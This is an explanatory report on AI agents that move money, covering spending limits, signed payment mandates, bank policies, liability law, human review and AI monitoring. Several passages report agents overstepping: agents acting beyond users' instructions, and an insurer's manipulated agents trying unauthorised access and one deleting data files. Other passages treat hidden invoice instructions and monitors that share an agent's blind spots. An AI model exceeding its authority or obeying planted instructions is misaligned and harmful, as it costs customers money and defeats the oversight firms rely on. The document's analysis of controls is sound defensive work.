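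The agent's own post is less helpful. ForkLog quotes the agent as writing that it "tried to send a beggar four dollars", although the man had asked for 4 SOL.

If the wallet's software had refused any transfer above $500, it would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's mistake without anyone needing to react. A small separate wallet for donations would have worked too. Finder is too pessimistic about limits. It argues that none of the safeguards it lists, such as spending limits and manual approval, would have stopped Lobstar Wilde, because the agent was not a customer of the platforms offering them and made its mistake before anyone could react. After a restart, an agent should also work out what it owns from the blockchain's records, which a crash on its own computer can't erase.

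### Why 99.9% per step is not enough

Lobstar Wilde may have handled hundreds of messages and trades correctly before that transfer. An agent can be right almost every time and still be likely to make a mistake somewhere in a long task. If it gets each step wrong with probability e, and errors are independent, the chance of completing n steps without an error is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

An agent that has a 99.9% chance of getting each step right completes a 50-step task without error about 95% of the time, a 500-step task about 61% of the time, and a 5,000-step task less than 1% of the time.

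Errors are often not independent, which can make the figure better or worse. Suppose the agent still averages one error per thousand steps, but the errors come in bunches of ten because one wrong belief spoils several steps. About 95% of the 500-step tasks then finish without any error, and the remaining 5% contain around ten errors each. A bank might prefer this pattern if it can recognise the bad runs early, but it would be worse off if the ten errors were ten payments to the same wrong account.

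The error rate can also rise during a task, as the early vending tests suggested. If it is 0.1% per step for the first 250 steps and 0.5% for the next 250, the chance of a faultless run is 22%, compared with 61% if the rate stays at 0.1% throughout. Tests that use only short tasks would not detect this rise.

Checking helps a great deal. If a check catches a share d of the errors and somebody corrects them in time, the formula becomes

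P = (1 − e × (1 − d))ⁿ

A check that catches nine errors in ten raises the chance of completing 500 steps without an uncaught error from 61% to 95%. But if the checker is a copy of the same model and shares a fifth of its blind spots, it can catch at most eight errors in ten, which limits the chance to about 90%. Comparing an amount with a bank statement doesn't have this weakness.

The timing of checks also matters. Suppose a perfect check at the end of the 500 steps makes the agent start again whenever it finds an error. The agent will need about 825 steps on average to produce a correct result. If the same check runs every 50 steps and the agent repeats only the 50 steps that contained the error, the average falls to about 526.

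Repeating a step only works if the firm can undo it. In a payment task of 500 steps, most might involve reading documents, looking up records and filling in fields, and perhaps three send money. If the agent performs each of those three correctly 99.9% of the time, it will send all three payments as intended in 99.7% of tasks. That figure leaves out errors made in earlier steps. If the agent copies the wrong account number at step 40, it can carry out the transfer at step 400 perfectly and still pay the wrong account. The check before each payment therefore has to use the original invoice and the supplier's confirmed bank details, not the agent's own notes.

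## How is an AI agent's authority to move money limited, and who bears the loss?

Even a good check before each payment will miss some errors, so a firm also has to limit how much an agent can lose by restricting its authority, preferably in software that the agent can't change. When an error gets through, who bears the loss can depend on details that seemed unimportant beforehand, such as whose password the agent used.

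### The limits, one by one

An agent should have its own identity, but some customers give it their bank password. According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), the bank's systems then can't distinguish the agent from the customer, and the agent has all of the customer's permissions. With separate credentials, the bank can set lower limits for the agent, record its actions separately and block it without locking the customer out. The Financial Stability Board's June draft recommended giving each agent a documented identifier and giving agents and their sub-agents (agents they start to do part of a task) only the access they need. Sub-agents should share one spending limit, because otherwise an agent that may spend €5,000 could start ten sub-agents, each with the same limit, and spend another €50,000.

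A separately funded account limits the loss to its balance, which would have saved most of Lobstar Wilde's tokens. The account shouldn't have an overdraft or refill automatically, since either would let the agent spend money that nobody meant to give it.

A list of permitted payees stops the agent from paying anyone else, provided the agent can't add names to it. In a trading account, the list of permitted assets can matter more than the balance. An agent with $10,000 that may only buy shares outright can lose at most $10,000. Suppose it may also sell borrowed shares, and it sells 200 at $50 each, for $10,000. If the price rises to $150 before the broker closes the position, buying the shares back costs $30,000, so the agent loses $20,000, twice what was in the account.

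Caps limit the size of each transaction and the daily or monthly total, and a person approves anything above a set threshold. The approver should see the payee and amount from the payment instruction itself, not from the agent's summary.

The agent's authority should also expire. An agent that buys equipment for a trade fair in March doesn't need to buy anything in April. Expiry works even if everyone forgets about the agent, whereas revocation depends on someone noticing a problem. Automatic end dates would have helped the US agency that let the operators of retired software robots keep their access for months.

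An agent's authority to move money has to be revoked at the bank or in the wallet's software, because telling the agent to stop works only if it obeys. The revocation must also cover anything the agent has set up or passed on, such as scheduled payments, sub-agents, and card details saved with a shop.

### Two hundred payments of €4,900

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers, and a person has to approve any payment above €5,000. The agent can then send 200 payments of €4,900, totalling €980,000, without approval. A fault that made it send the same €4,900 payment 200 times would have the same result, even if the agent wasn't trying to avoid the rule.

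The company can add a limit of €50,000 a day on the agent's total payments. It can also name 12 permitted suppliers and cap what each receives without approval at €10,000 a month. Finally, it can move the agent's money to a separate account, which an employee funds with €80,000 once a month. The table shows the most the agent could send without approval as the company adds each limit, assuming 21 working days in a month.

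| Limits in force | In one day | In one month | To one supplier in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval above €5,000 only | Whatever the account holds | Whatever the account holds | Whatever the account holds |
| Plus €50,000 a day in total | €50,000 | €1,050,000 | €1,050,000 |
| Plus €10,000 a month for each of 12 suppliers | €50,000 | €120,000 | €10,000 |
| Plus a separate account with €80,000 | €50,000 | €80,000 | €10,000 |

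The daily total prevents a large, sudden loss but does little to stop a gradual one. An agent that sends €50,000 to the wrong place every working day will have sent more than the original €980,000 by the end of the month. The cap per supplier helps most against the most common kind of payment fraud, in which a criminal persuades the company to change one supplier's bank details. The cap would reduce the amount stolen from €1 million to €10,000.

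These figures hold only if the bank counts payments correctly. If the daily total resets at midnight, the agent can send €50,000 just before and another €50,000 just after, so the total should cover any 24-hour period. It should also include payments that the agent has sent but the bank hasn't completed. Some of Knight's position limits didn't count outstanding orders. The cap should apply to each supplier rather than each bank account, because a supplier with three accounts could otherwise receive €30,000.

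If a company has accounts at four banks and each bank enforces a €50,000 daily total, an agent could still move €200,000 in a day. Stephen T, an individual who commented on the Financial Stability Board's draft, made a similar point about fraud: agents' activity can look low-risk to each institution when none sees the whole pattern. The company can see its accounts at all four banks, so it has to track the combined total itself.

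Tight caps also stop legitimate payments. If one supplier normally bills €25,000 a month, a €10,000 cap sends most of its bills to a person. The company could give that supplier a cap of €30,000 and accept that a fraud involving its account would cost more.

### What a signed mandate proves

When a customer's agent asks for a payment, the bank needs to verify what the customer authorised without relying only on the agent's claim. One solution is a signed mandate, which records what the agent may do, for whom, up to what amount and until when. Google published the best-known design, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025.

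Suppose a manufacturer wants its agent to buy a replacement pump for at most €4,500, from either of two suppliers, by 30 June. The agent puts these terms into a mandate. An employee reads it on her own phone and signs it with a private key stored there. Once the agent finds a pump, the supplier signs an offer stating the item and price, so neither side can change them later.

Whoever checks the mandate can verify the employee's signature with her public key, a number that can be used to test signatures but not to create them. If somebody has changed €4,500 to €45,000, the signature no longer matches the text. The checker then compares the price, supplier and date with the mandate, and refuses the payment if any of them breaks the mandate's terms.

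In the first version of Google's protocol, one kind of mandate records a purchase the customer has approved in detail, and another records the conditions under which the agent may buy while the customer is away. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the customer's bank that an agent took part and whether the customer was present. The bank may not see everything in the first two mandates, which are mainly evidence for a later dispute.

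The card networks have built related systems. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, lets an online shop verify that the program visiting its website is an agent Visa has approved. The agent signs its requests to the shop, and each signature is valid only for that site and for a short time. The signature identifies the agent but doesn't by itself show what the customer asked for. Mastercard issues "agentic tokens", substitute card numbers tied to a registered agent, so a bank can cancel the agent's number without cancelling the customer's card. In March 2026 Mastercard also presented Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. It is a signed record that connects the customer's identity and instructions with the purchase that followed.

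A signature proves that someone with the key signed exactly this text, but not how often the agent has used the mandate. The mandate remains valid after it is used, so a bank that keeps no record of earlier payments could accept one €4,900 mandate 200 times, bringing the company's total payments back to €980,000.

A signature also can't prove that the agent understood the request. Suppose the employee asked for a pump that fits the factory's existing pipes, but the agent wrote only "a replacement pump" in the mandate. If it then buys a pump that doesn't fit, for €4,300 from a permitted supplier before the deadline, the purchase passes every check. In the first version of Google's protocol, the agent writes a plain-language description of what the customer wants, and the customer confirms it. She can catch a misunderstanding this way only if it shows in the description. She may also sign without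 reading, or a compromised screen may show her false text, as happened to Bybit's signers.

Mandates still help when customer and bank disagree. Stephen T also raised the risk of repudiation, where a customer denies having authorised what an agent did. If the payment broke the mandate's terms, the customer can point to the term it broke. If the payment complied, she has to argue that she didn't mean what she signed, which is much harder. The protocol provides evidence for the dispute, but contracts and payment law determine who bears the loss.

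### From "synthetic employees" to risk-based triggers

The Financial Stability Board's June draft listed non-binding practices that firms could choose from. For agents that carry out financial transactions, it suggested requiring a person's approval or dual authorisation (maker-checker) above a certain value, and recording everything the agent does with money. It also suggested that firms restrict agents' direct access to payment systems and have a person execute the payment. This loses much of the agent's speed but restores the delay that used to protect large payments.

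The draft also covers what an agent does before it pays. Firms would define prohibited actions and keep an agent away from outside systems and other agents until they were confident it could deal with them safely. They would also monitor which tools and data it uses. An agent that needs one supplier's record but opens 5,000 has probably exceeded its task, even if it hasn't spent anything. The firm and its staff remain accountable even where software does most of the monitoring.

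The comments came from bank and insurance associations, AI companies and private individuals (Financial Stability Board [FSB], 2026). The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), a trade body for large banks and dealers, welcomed the consultation in a letter of 21 July. The Institute of International Finance, another industry group, called the draft's account of benefits and risks "fair and balanced" in a response published by the FSB. It particularly welcomed the point that not adopting AI can also create risks.

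The Board published the final version on 15 October. It contains 12 practices, four on governance across the firm and eight on managing AI from development to retirement. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) describes them as a toolkit that firms can adapt and the Board will update as necessary. But the Board became firmer about agents. CNA reports that more intensive human oversight "will be critical" for higher-risk uses, and that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval.

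A trigger based on risk can be much better than one amount for every payment. A review is worth its cost if it prevents a larger loss on average, so a firm could set the threshold roughly as

threshold = cost of a review ÷ (chance the payment is wrong × share of errors the reviewer catches × share of the money lost)

Suppose a review costs €4 and catches 80% of errors. If one payment in 1,000 to a known supplier is wrong and the company can't recover any of it, review is worth its cost above a threshold of 4 ÷ (0.001 × 0.8 × 1) = €5,000. For a supplier whose bank details have just changed, the chance of an error might be one in 50, which lowers the threshold to €250. If the company can usually recover 90% of a mistaken payment to a known supplier, the threshold for known suppliers rises to €50,000. A single limit of €5,000 would send a lot of harmless payments to reviewers and let through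 a €4,900 payment to a new account.

The Board also dropped the phrase "synthetic employees" from its draft, which had suggested adapting a firm's human resources controls to treat agents that way. The final text instead warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, as CNA and PYMNTS report.

Some personnel controls suit agents, such as removing access when someone leaves. Years of good work can justify raising an employee's spending limit, but relying on an agent's record in the same way is dangerous because a new model or prompt can change its behaviour overnight. Agents also lack the fear of dismissal or prosecution that may restrain an employee. And 50 copies of one agent can all make the same mistake at the same time, whereas 50 clerks would make somewhat different ones. The spending limit should therefore apply to all copies combined,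 and the company should lower it again after a major change to the agent.

### Why large US banks blocked outside agents

All this applies only if the bank accepts the agent. In October 2026 several large American financial firms refused outside agents that their customers had brought. National Law Review attributes the timing to Meta's launch of its personal assistant Muse several weeks earlier, which raised the prospect of customers giving an agent their bank logins and telling it to manage the household's cash.

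| Firm | Outside agents using a customer's login | What the firm allows or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks them | Read-only data through approved providers |
| Citigroup | Does not permit them | Limited read-only data through approved providers |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks them | Plans connections that can read data but not move money |
| Wells Fargo | Allows them at the customer's risk | May limit or end an agent's access at any time |

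Morgan Stanley also blocks outside agents. Bank of America restricts them while it works out who would be liable for payments they authorise, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a human to authorise any money leaving an account.

There is less evidence of harm than these measures suggest. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* separates two reports that others tend to merge. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, confirmed that banks were blocking agents from operating inside accounts and making transactions. Axios reported that some agents seemed to act beyond their users' instructions and that some had contacted bank call centres. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed report of a customer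 losing money. A banking source told Reuters that agents' access to accounts isn't automatically unauthorised, since customers had often shared their logins voluntarily.

Morgan Stanley said it had not seen any rogue agents on its platforms. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the company blocks ten to twenty attempts a week, very few for a broker with tens of millions of accounts. JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon predicted that there "could be thousands" of rogue agents, according to Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*.

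Banks also have a commercial reason to keep these agents out. An agent could move a customer's idle money from a current account paying about 0.1% interest to something paying 3.3% or more. On $20,000, the customer would earn at least $660 a year instead of $20. National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. Agents do create a real security problem, because they misread instructions and are deceived by strangers. A bank could reduce that problem by giving agents their own credentials with low limits, but the firms that offer only read-only access have so far chosen not to.

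Schwab plans to build its connections on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI programs to outside tools and data. Schwab has to make them read-only through the permissions it grants, because the standard doesn't do this itself. A mistake in those permissions could let an agent trade.

### Who pays when the agent is wrong

Two of the banks have tried to put the loss on the customer by contract. Under JPMorgan Chase's terms from 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does, and the bank will treat the agent's instructions as the customer's own. Wells Fargo's new terms, effective from 24 November 2026, treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer and disclaim any duty to monitor agents. According to National Law Review's summary, the Wells Fargo clause allows agents and moves the risk to the customer, although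 Business Today describes both banks as prohibiting unauthorised automated access. JPMorgan prohibits such access and also moves the risk to the customer, so if its block misses an agent, its terms still leave the customer with the loss.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits the effect of such terms on American consumers. A customer who reports a stolen password within two business days of learning about the theft loses at most $50. One who reports later usually loses at most $500, but can lose far more by failing to report transfers within 60 days of the bank statement. However, a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the password to the person who made it, unless the customer has told the bank that this person may no longer use the account.

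An AI agent isn't a person in law, but a court could still apply that exception to it, or treat it as a tool the customer used to make the transfer. Either way, the customer would probably bear the loss from an ordinary mistake by an agent that had their password.

It is less clear what happens if a stranger manipulates the agent, for example with instructions hidden in an invoice. The customer never gave the stranger permission, so the transfer looks more like theft. JPMorgan's and Wells Fargo's terms would apparently still treat it as the customer's own instruction. But a contract can't waive the rights the Act gives consumers, so a customer could challenge those terms in court. The second IBTimes UK article reasonably concludes that responsibility would depend on the circumstances, the law and the contract.

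The Act generally doesn't cover transfers whose main purpose is to buy or sell regulated securities. So if an agent with permission to trade buys the wrong shares, its owner can't use the Act to recover the loss from the broker and has to rely on the account agreement and securities law.

In the EU, a bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A record that somebody used the right credentials doesn't necessarily prove that the customer consented. A customer who was grossly negligent can lose the right to a refund, and a bank might argue that giving an agent one's password was gross negligence. If the agent had authority but entered the wrong account number, the customer authorised the payment, and the bank generally has to make only reasonable efforts to recover the money.

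The customer may also try to claim from the company that supplied the agent, but software contracts commonly cap such claims. A customer who pays €200 a month under a contract that limits liability to one year's fees can recover at most €2,400 of a €50,000 loss.

American businesses, which send most of the large payments, have less protection than consumers. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted for wire transfers, lets a bank and a business agree on a security procedure, such as a code or a call back. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the business usually bears the loss even when nobody authorised the transfer. The business can avoid the loss by proving that the thief didn't gain access through its staff or systems, which is difficult if the thief used its AI agent.

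A business is better protected if it agrees the agent's limits with its bank in writing. Under Article 4A, the bank can rely on the security procedure only if it also complied with the customer's written restrictions on which payment orders it may accept. If the agreement allows the agent's account to send $50,000 a day and the bank sends $980,000, the business has a strong claim for the excess. If the business had put the limit only in the agent's prompt, the bank would not have broken any agreement by sending the money.

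## Can people supervise systems that act faster than they can read?

The limits a business agrees with its bank can stop an agent from sending too much money, but not from sending a permitted amount by mistake. An agent could stay within every limit and still pay a genuine supplier $3,000 for goods that never arrived. To find that mistake, a person or another program has to check the payment itself, ideally before it becomes final.

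### Approving, watching or setting limits

A person can approve each action before it takes effect, which regulators call a human in the loop. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and intervenes if something looks wrong. A person can also decide in advance what the system may do and review the results afterwards. The Financial Stability Board calls this "human-in-command" and considers it suitable for highly autonomous systems such as agents.

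The right arrangement for a task depends mainly on how long the action can wait and whether the firm can undo it.

| Task | How long it can wait | Can the firm undo it? | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First payment to a new account | Usually hours | Rarely, once final | A person approves it |
| Moving coins out of a cold wallet | Often a day | Almost never | Several people approve it |
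| Selling a large holding over a day | Minutes, for most of the order | Yes, at a cost | A person watches and can stop it |
| Quoting prices as a market maker | Milliseconds | Yes, at a cost | A person sets limits and reviews afterwards |
| Matching ledger entries overnight | Until the books close | Yes | A person sets limits and reviews afterwards |

Watching a system helps only if the person can notice a problem, understand it and stop the system before most of the harm is done. If a program is selling $10 million of shares evenly over a trading day of six and a half hours, someone who needs five minutes to react can stop it after about $130,000 of sales. The same person could not stop a mistaken instant payment, because it completes within seconds.

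Firms often combine these arrangements. A portfolio manager approves the total of a share order, a trader watches the algorithm sell it, and compliance staff review the trades the next day. The Board also counts a customer's right to contest a decision as a form of oversight. Subpostmasters who used Horizon had no such right, although they were often the first to know that a figure was wrong.

### Ten hours of alerts

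Suppose an agent carries out 10,000 actions a day, of which 0.1%, or ten, are wrong. If people spent three minutes approving each action, they would need 500 hours a day, the work of more than 60 full-time staff. The firm instead uses a monitoring program that catches 90% of the wrong actions but also flags 2% of the sound ones:

10 × 0.90 = 9 real errors

9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200 false alarms

Reviewing 209 alerts a day at three minutes each takes almost ten and a half hours. A single reviewer would get through 160 in an eight-hour day and leave 49, which would contain about two of the nine wrong actions the monitor flagged. The monitor missed the tenth, so no reviewer sees it.

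Only one alert in 23 is real, so a reviewer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 96% of the time. On most days, the reviewer would see no sign that this was a bad habit. The Citigroup trader who dismissed 711 warnings in 2022 was using a system that encouraged this habit.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| | Alerts a day | Real errors among them | Reviewing time |
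|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 209 | 9 | 10.4 hours |
| Monitor catches 99% of errors | 210 | 9.9 | 10.5 hours |
| Agent makes a tenth as many errors | 201 | 0.9 | 10.0 hours |
| Monitor flags 0.2% of sound actions | 29 | 9 | 1.4 hours |

An agent that makes fewer errors hardly reduces the reviewers' work, because nearly all their alerts are for sound actions. It also makes their job harder in one way, since they now see only about one real error a day among 200 false alarms.

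Reducing false alarms saves far more time, but a firm often has to make the monitor less sensitive to do it. Reviewers can still find more errors overall. Suppose the less sensitive monitor catches only seven of the ten errors but produces 27 alerts instead of 209. Reviewers who read 27 alerts carefully might recognise 90% of the real ones, or 6.3 errors. If they skim 209 alerts and recognise 60% of the nine real ones, they find only 5.4.

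The firm also has to decide whether to hold a payment when it triggers an alert. Holding every flagged payment delays about 200 correct payments a day, but if the firm lets them through, the reviewer may find an error only after the money has gone. Holding only the flagged payments that the firm could not recover reduces both problems.

### Do reviewers correct the machine?

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, could make these figures worse. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some advice came from an AI designed to be fair, and some from a generic one that discriminated. The professionals followed the advice in about 55% of cases, whichever AI gave it.

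They therefore rejected much of the advice, but no more of it when it came from the discriminatory AI. This failure differs from blind obedience, and telling staff to be more sceptical might only make them reject more good advice. Unlike the reviewers' supervision, improving the system helped. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission group, using the fair AI reduced gender bias without eliminating it.

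Discrimination is also unusually hard to see in a single case. Each refused loan may look reasonable, and the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of them. A reviewer who approves cases one by one is likely to miss it, while an analyst who looks at the totals afterwards might find it quickly. A payment to the wrong account should be easier to catch, because the reviewer can compare the account with the supplier's confirmed details.

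Reviewers might find a system easier to supervise if it explained its decisions. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, reports an experiment on this with 8,860 UK adults. Each participant judged five invented credit decisions, knowing that the algorithm could make mistakes, and earned money for correct answers. Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups, each shown a different kind of explanation: one saw all the data available to the algorithm, another saw which factors mattered to the decision, and two saw combinations of these, in one case with the exact rule.

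Participants who received more information about the algorithm's inner workings felt more confident judging its decisions, but on average judged them less well. The plain list of data worked best overall. It helped people notice when the algorithm had ignored something relevant, but made them worse at noticing when a piece of data was wrong.

The researchers suggest two possible reasons. Additional information may make the error harder to notice, or a description of the rule may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed the rule instead of whether the rule made sense. The second resembles what happened at Citibank, where three approvers were satisfied that the PRINCIPAL box was ticked, but none established whether ticking that box alone was enough.

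These were consumers judging a simplified algorithm, and trained payment reviewers might do better. But an experiment outside finance also found little benefit from explanations. ScienceBlog reports that Maria De-Arteaga's team showed people an AI's guesses, based on online biographies, about whether someone was a teacher or a professor. Participants could override the AI, but explanations didn't make their decisions better or fairer.

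People are probably most useful when they know something the system doesn't. HIIG, a German research institute, considers human judgement indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases. For example, a loan officer may know that an applicant's shop had a bad quarter because the street outside was closed for repairs. A payment reviewer can call the supplier, which takes longer than reading the agent's explanation but provides new information.

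The Financial Stability Board's June draft recommended investigating reviewers who approve everything and rewarding the quality of reviewers' decisions. A firm can measure that quality by planting harmless errors that it already knows about. If it hides 20 among a month's alerts, a reviewer who normally recognises 90% of such errors will find fewer than 15 only about 1% of the time, while one who recognises half will find fewer than 15 about 98% of the time. The tests take an hour of reviewing and also give the reviewer a reason to keep reading.

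### Approving everything, or only what is dangerous

In *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech at a European Central Bank conference, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said it was "unlikely to be realistic" for firms to have a human in the loop for all agent actions (Breeden, 2026). She expects agents to buy things for consumers and to devise and carry out trading strategies. If a customer tells an agent to keep the fridge full but has to approve every carton of milk, the agent saves little effort.

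Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described the speech as a potential shift by regulators, who had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient for AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record similar doubts about human approval among members of an expert group that advises the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. Members observed that firms rely widely on human approval, although it may not be practical everywhere. They suggested more use of wargaming, in which a firm rehearses bad outcomes, including how the system responds to unexpected data. A rehearsal may reveal a missing control, but it can't stop an individual wrong payment.

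The volume of work supports Breeden's argument. The bank whose agent proposes card-fraud rules monitors more than 80 million signals a day, according to The Asian Banker. Reviewing each one for a second would take about 2,800 people working eight-hour days. The bank's analysts instead approve each new rule, and each approval covers a very large number of automatic decisions.

The case for requiring human approval of the most dangerous actions is still strong. Perhaps 40 of the agent's 10,000 daily actions are large payments or payments to new accounts. One person could spend ten minutes on each and finish in under seven hours, with enough time to call some of the suppliers. That person could also catch errors that the monitor failed to flag.

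Approval also offers some protection when an outsider manipulates the agent. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study, from the Financial Stability Board's final report, in which a large life insurer tested its agents. Testers could manipulate them into trying to access systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files. If only a person can approve a deletion or a large payment, a manipulated agent still has to get its request past that person.

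The Board's voluntary practices let each firm choose what triggers an approval. One reason for the law to set a common minimum is that a bank that makes customers wait might lose them to a faster competitor, while customers and other banks bear part of the losses if the faster one fails. But a legal threshold in dollars would be crude, for the same reasons as a single company-wide threshold, and some firms would satisfy it by having an employee approve transactions without reviewing them.

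Trading needs different treatment because prices move while a person reviews an order. If a person takes three minutes to approve a $10 million hedge in shares whose price has a volatility of 20% a year, the price will typically move by about 0.11%, or $11,000, in that time. The move is as likely to help as to hurt, so a firm could accept the delay for an occasional large hedge. It couldn't accept that delay for a market maker's quotes, because faster traders would take every quote that had become too generous while the approver was reading.

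A sensible rule would therefore require human approval for large, irreversible transfers and leave most individual trades to automatic limits. This is compatible with Breeden's argument, which was only about approving every action.

### Software that watches software

Another program can read everything an agent does if people can't. In a draft, the Financial Stability Board expected firms to use more AI for monitoring as their uses of AI multiply. The Asian Banker, citing IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, reports that some securities regulators are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI.

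An AI monitor can examine every step in an agent's log and flag unusual activity that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a company with 30 employees buying 400 office chairs. It can also sort the alerts from a first monitor. Suppose a second monitor clears 90% of the 200 false alarms but mistakenly clears 10% of the nine real errors. That leaves about 28 alerts, eight of them real, and cuts the reviewers' work from more than ten hours to less than an hour and a half. It also means that roughly one more real error is missed each day.

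The calculation assumes that the second monitor doesn't share the mistakes of the agent or the first monitor. A monitor built on the agent's own model may well share them, like the second agent in Anthropic's shop. If four of the day's ten errors share a cause and the monitor misses all four, it catches 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 errors on average instead of nine. Daily alerts fall only from 209 to 205, so nobody is likely to notice the difference.

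An ordinary test might not reveal the problem either. If the firm tests the monitor with randomly mistyped amounts, it could still measure a catch rate of 90%. The test should include errors that the agent has made and invoices written to deceive it.

According to the Board's draft, comparing an AI's output with another system's helps most when the other system uses different data or methods. A monitor from another supplier is therefore an improvement, but perhaps a modest one, since two language models may have learned from much of the same text. A monitor that receives the delivery record directly from the carrier has evidence the agent could not have misreported, even if the monitor and the agent run on the same model.

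Fixed rules remain useful because they don't interpret anything. A payment cap only compares the payment with a limit, so the wording of an invoice can't change the result. An engineer can test it with payments just below, at and just above the limit, and it works in milliseconds even when the AI supplier's service is down. But it can't detect the $3,000 payment for missing goods, which an AI monitor might catch.

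The Bank of England's expert group discussed building in such rules through "execution boundaries", which separate the language model's reasoning from the conventional software that acts on it. The model might propose a payment, for example, but only a program with fixed limits could send it. Members said the technical means to build such guardrails were increasingly well established.

A firm also needs a plan for when the monitors find that the agent has become unreliable. The Board's draft mentions moving gradually from automatic to human operation, as an alternative to a full shutdown. But three reviewers who spend three minutes on each action can handle only 480 a day, less than 5% of the agent's 10,000. The firm has to decide beforehand which payments the reviewers will handle and how long the others can wait.

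### Who answers for the agent?

The UK's Senior Managers Regime makes named executives personally accountable for parts of a financial firm. It began with banks in 2016 and now covers most regulated firms. A regulator has to approve these executives before they start, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in an executive's area, the regulator can penalise that person only if it shows they didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. An executive is therefore not automatically liable when an agent loses money.

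Below that level, firms have to certify every year that certain employees, including those who approve or monitor trading algorithms, are fit for their jobs.

Personal accountability gives executives a reason to ask about an automated system's controls before a loss occurs. No executive can stop a payment that takes two seconds, but one with power over the system can refuse to launch the agent, insist on a cap or pay for a second reviewer. Knight's unconnected limit and Citigroup's missing basket limit were both control failures that existed long before the day of the loss.

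Accountability does much less for the reviewer with 209 alerts. Reviewing them would take two and a half hours longer than an eight-hour shift, and the threat of punishment doesn't change that. It may also lead the reviewer to block everything doubtful, or to write a careful justification for each approval instead of checking it. The Financial Stability Board's draft says effective oversight requires people with enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Accountability mainly provides the incentive, and the firm has to provide the ability and authority.

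Executives can face the same problem. An executive who can't inspect the supplier's model, doesn't control when it changes and learns about errors a week later may have few reasonable steps to take. The executive could then have a good defence, and the person the firm named as responsible couldn't have prevented the loss. The defence should be weaker if the executive accepted those conditions without objecting, because negotiating better ones was part of the job.

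Breeden said that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed, but did not say what they would contain. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that in January, MPs on the Treasury Committee criticised the "wait-and-see approach" of the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which they said was exposing the public to potentially serious harm. The two regulators agreed in April to take steps in response.

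A firm can test the arrangement without waiting for new rules. It can ask the named executive to have the agent stopped, without warning and at an inconvenient hour. It can then measure how long this takes and how many payments the agent could have sent in the meantime.

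## What happens when many firms' systems react to each other?

An executive may be able to have the firm's own agent stopped within minutes, but can't stop the agents at other firms, which trade in the same markets and can push down the prices of the firm's assets. Tests on recorded or simulated prices can't show how those agents will respond under market stress, so the market can fail even if every firm passes its own tests.

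### Safe alone, risky together

Suppose 40 funds each hold $2 billion of shares, and each has a rule to sell a tenth of them when prices become volatile. Each fund tests its rule and finds that it can sell $200 million in an afternoon without moving prices much. But when prices become volatile, all 40 sell on the same afternoon, and the market has to absorb $8 billion. The sales make prices more volatile, which triggers similar rules at funds with higher thresholds. This can happen even if the funds share no software, because their rules all respond to volatility.

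Shared models add to the problem. A market can produce sensible prices even if its traders are naive, but *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that this assumes the traders' errors are independent, which may not be true of agents running the same underlying model. If each of 100 agents independently has a 1% chance each day of wrongly selling everything, ten or more will do so on the same day about once in 13 million days. If their errors always coincide, all 100 will do so about one day in a hundred.

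Firms also depend on the same suppliers. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, including some at banks. Breeden cited it in her June speech and said that authorities should treat simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely than before. She asked whether important firms need completely separate backup systems, or whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic services, as Ukrainian banks arranged to do in 2022. A second AI supplier would be a good backup for one firm, but it may be overloaded if fifty firms switch to it on the same morning.

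Finally, firms can all stop trading at once. Liquidity, the ability to trade quickly without moving the price much, comes largely from market makers, and a market maker sensibly uses a kill switch to stop trading when its losses mount or its data look wrong. If ten market makers each offer to buy $50 million of shares, a $100 million sale uses a fifth of their offers, but if eight have withdrawn, the same sale uses all the offers that remain. Kill switches that protect each firm therefore make the market more fragile when many firms use them at the same time.

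### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss and ended the day down 348 points (MarketWatch, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash*, 2010). The staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, published their final findings on 30 September (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*).

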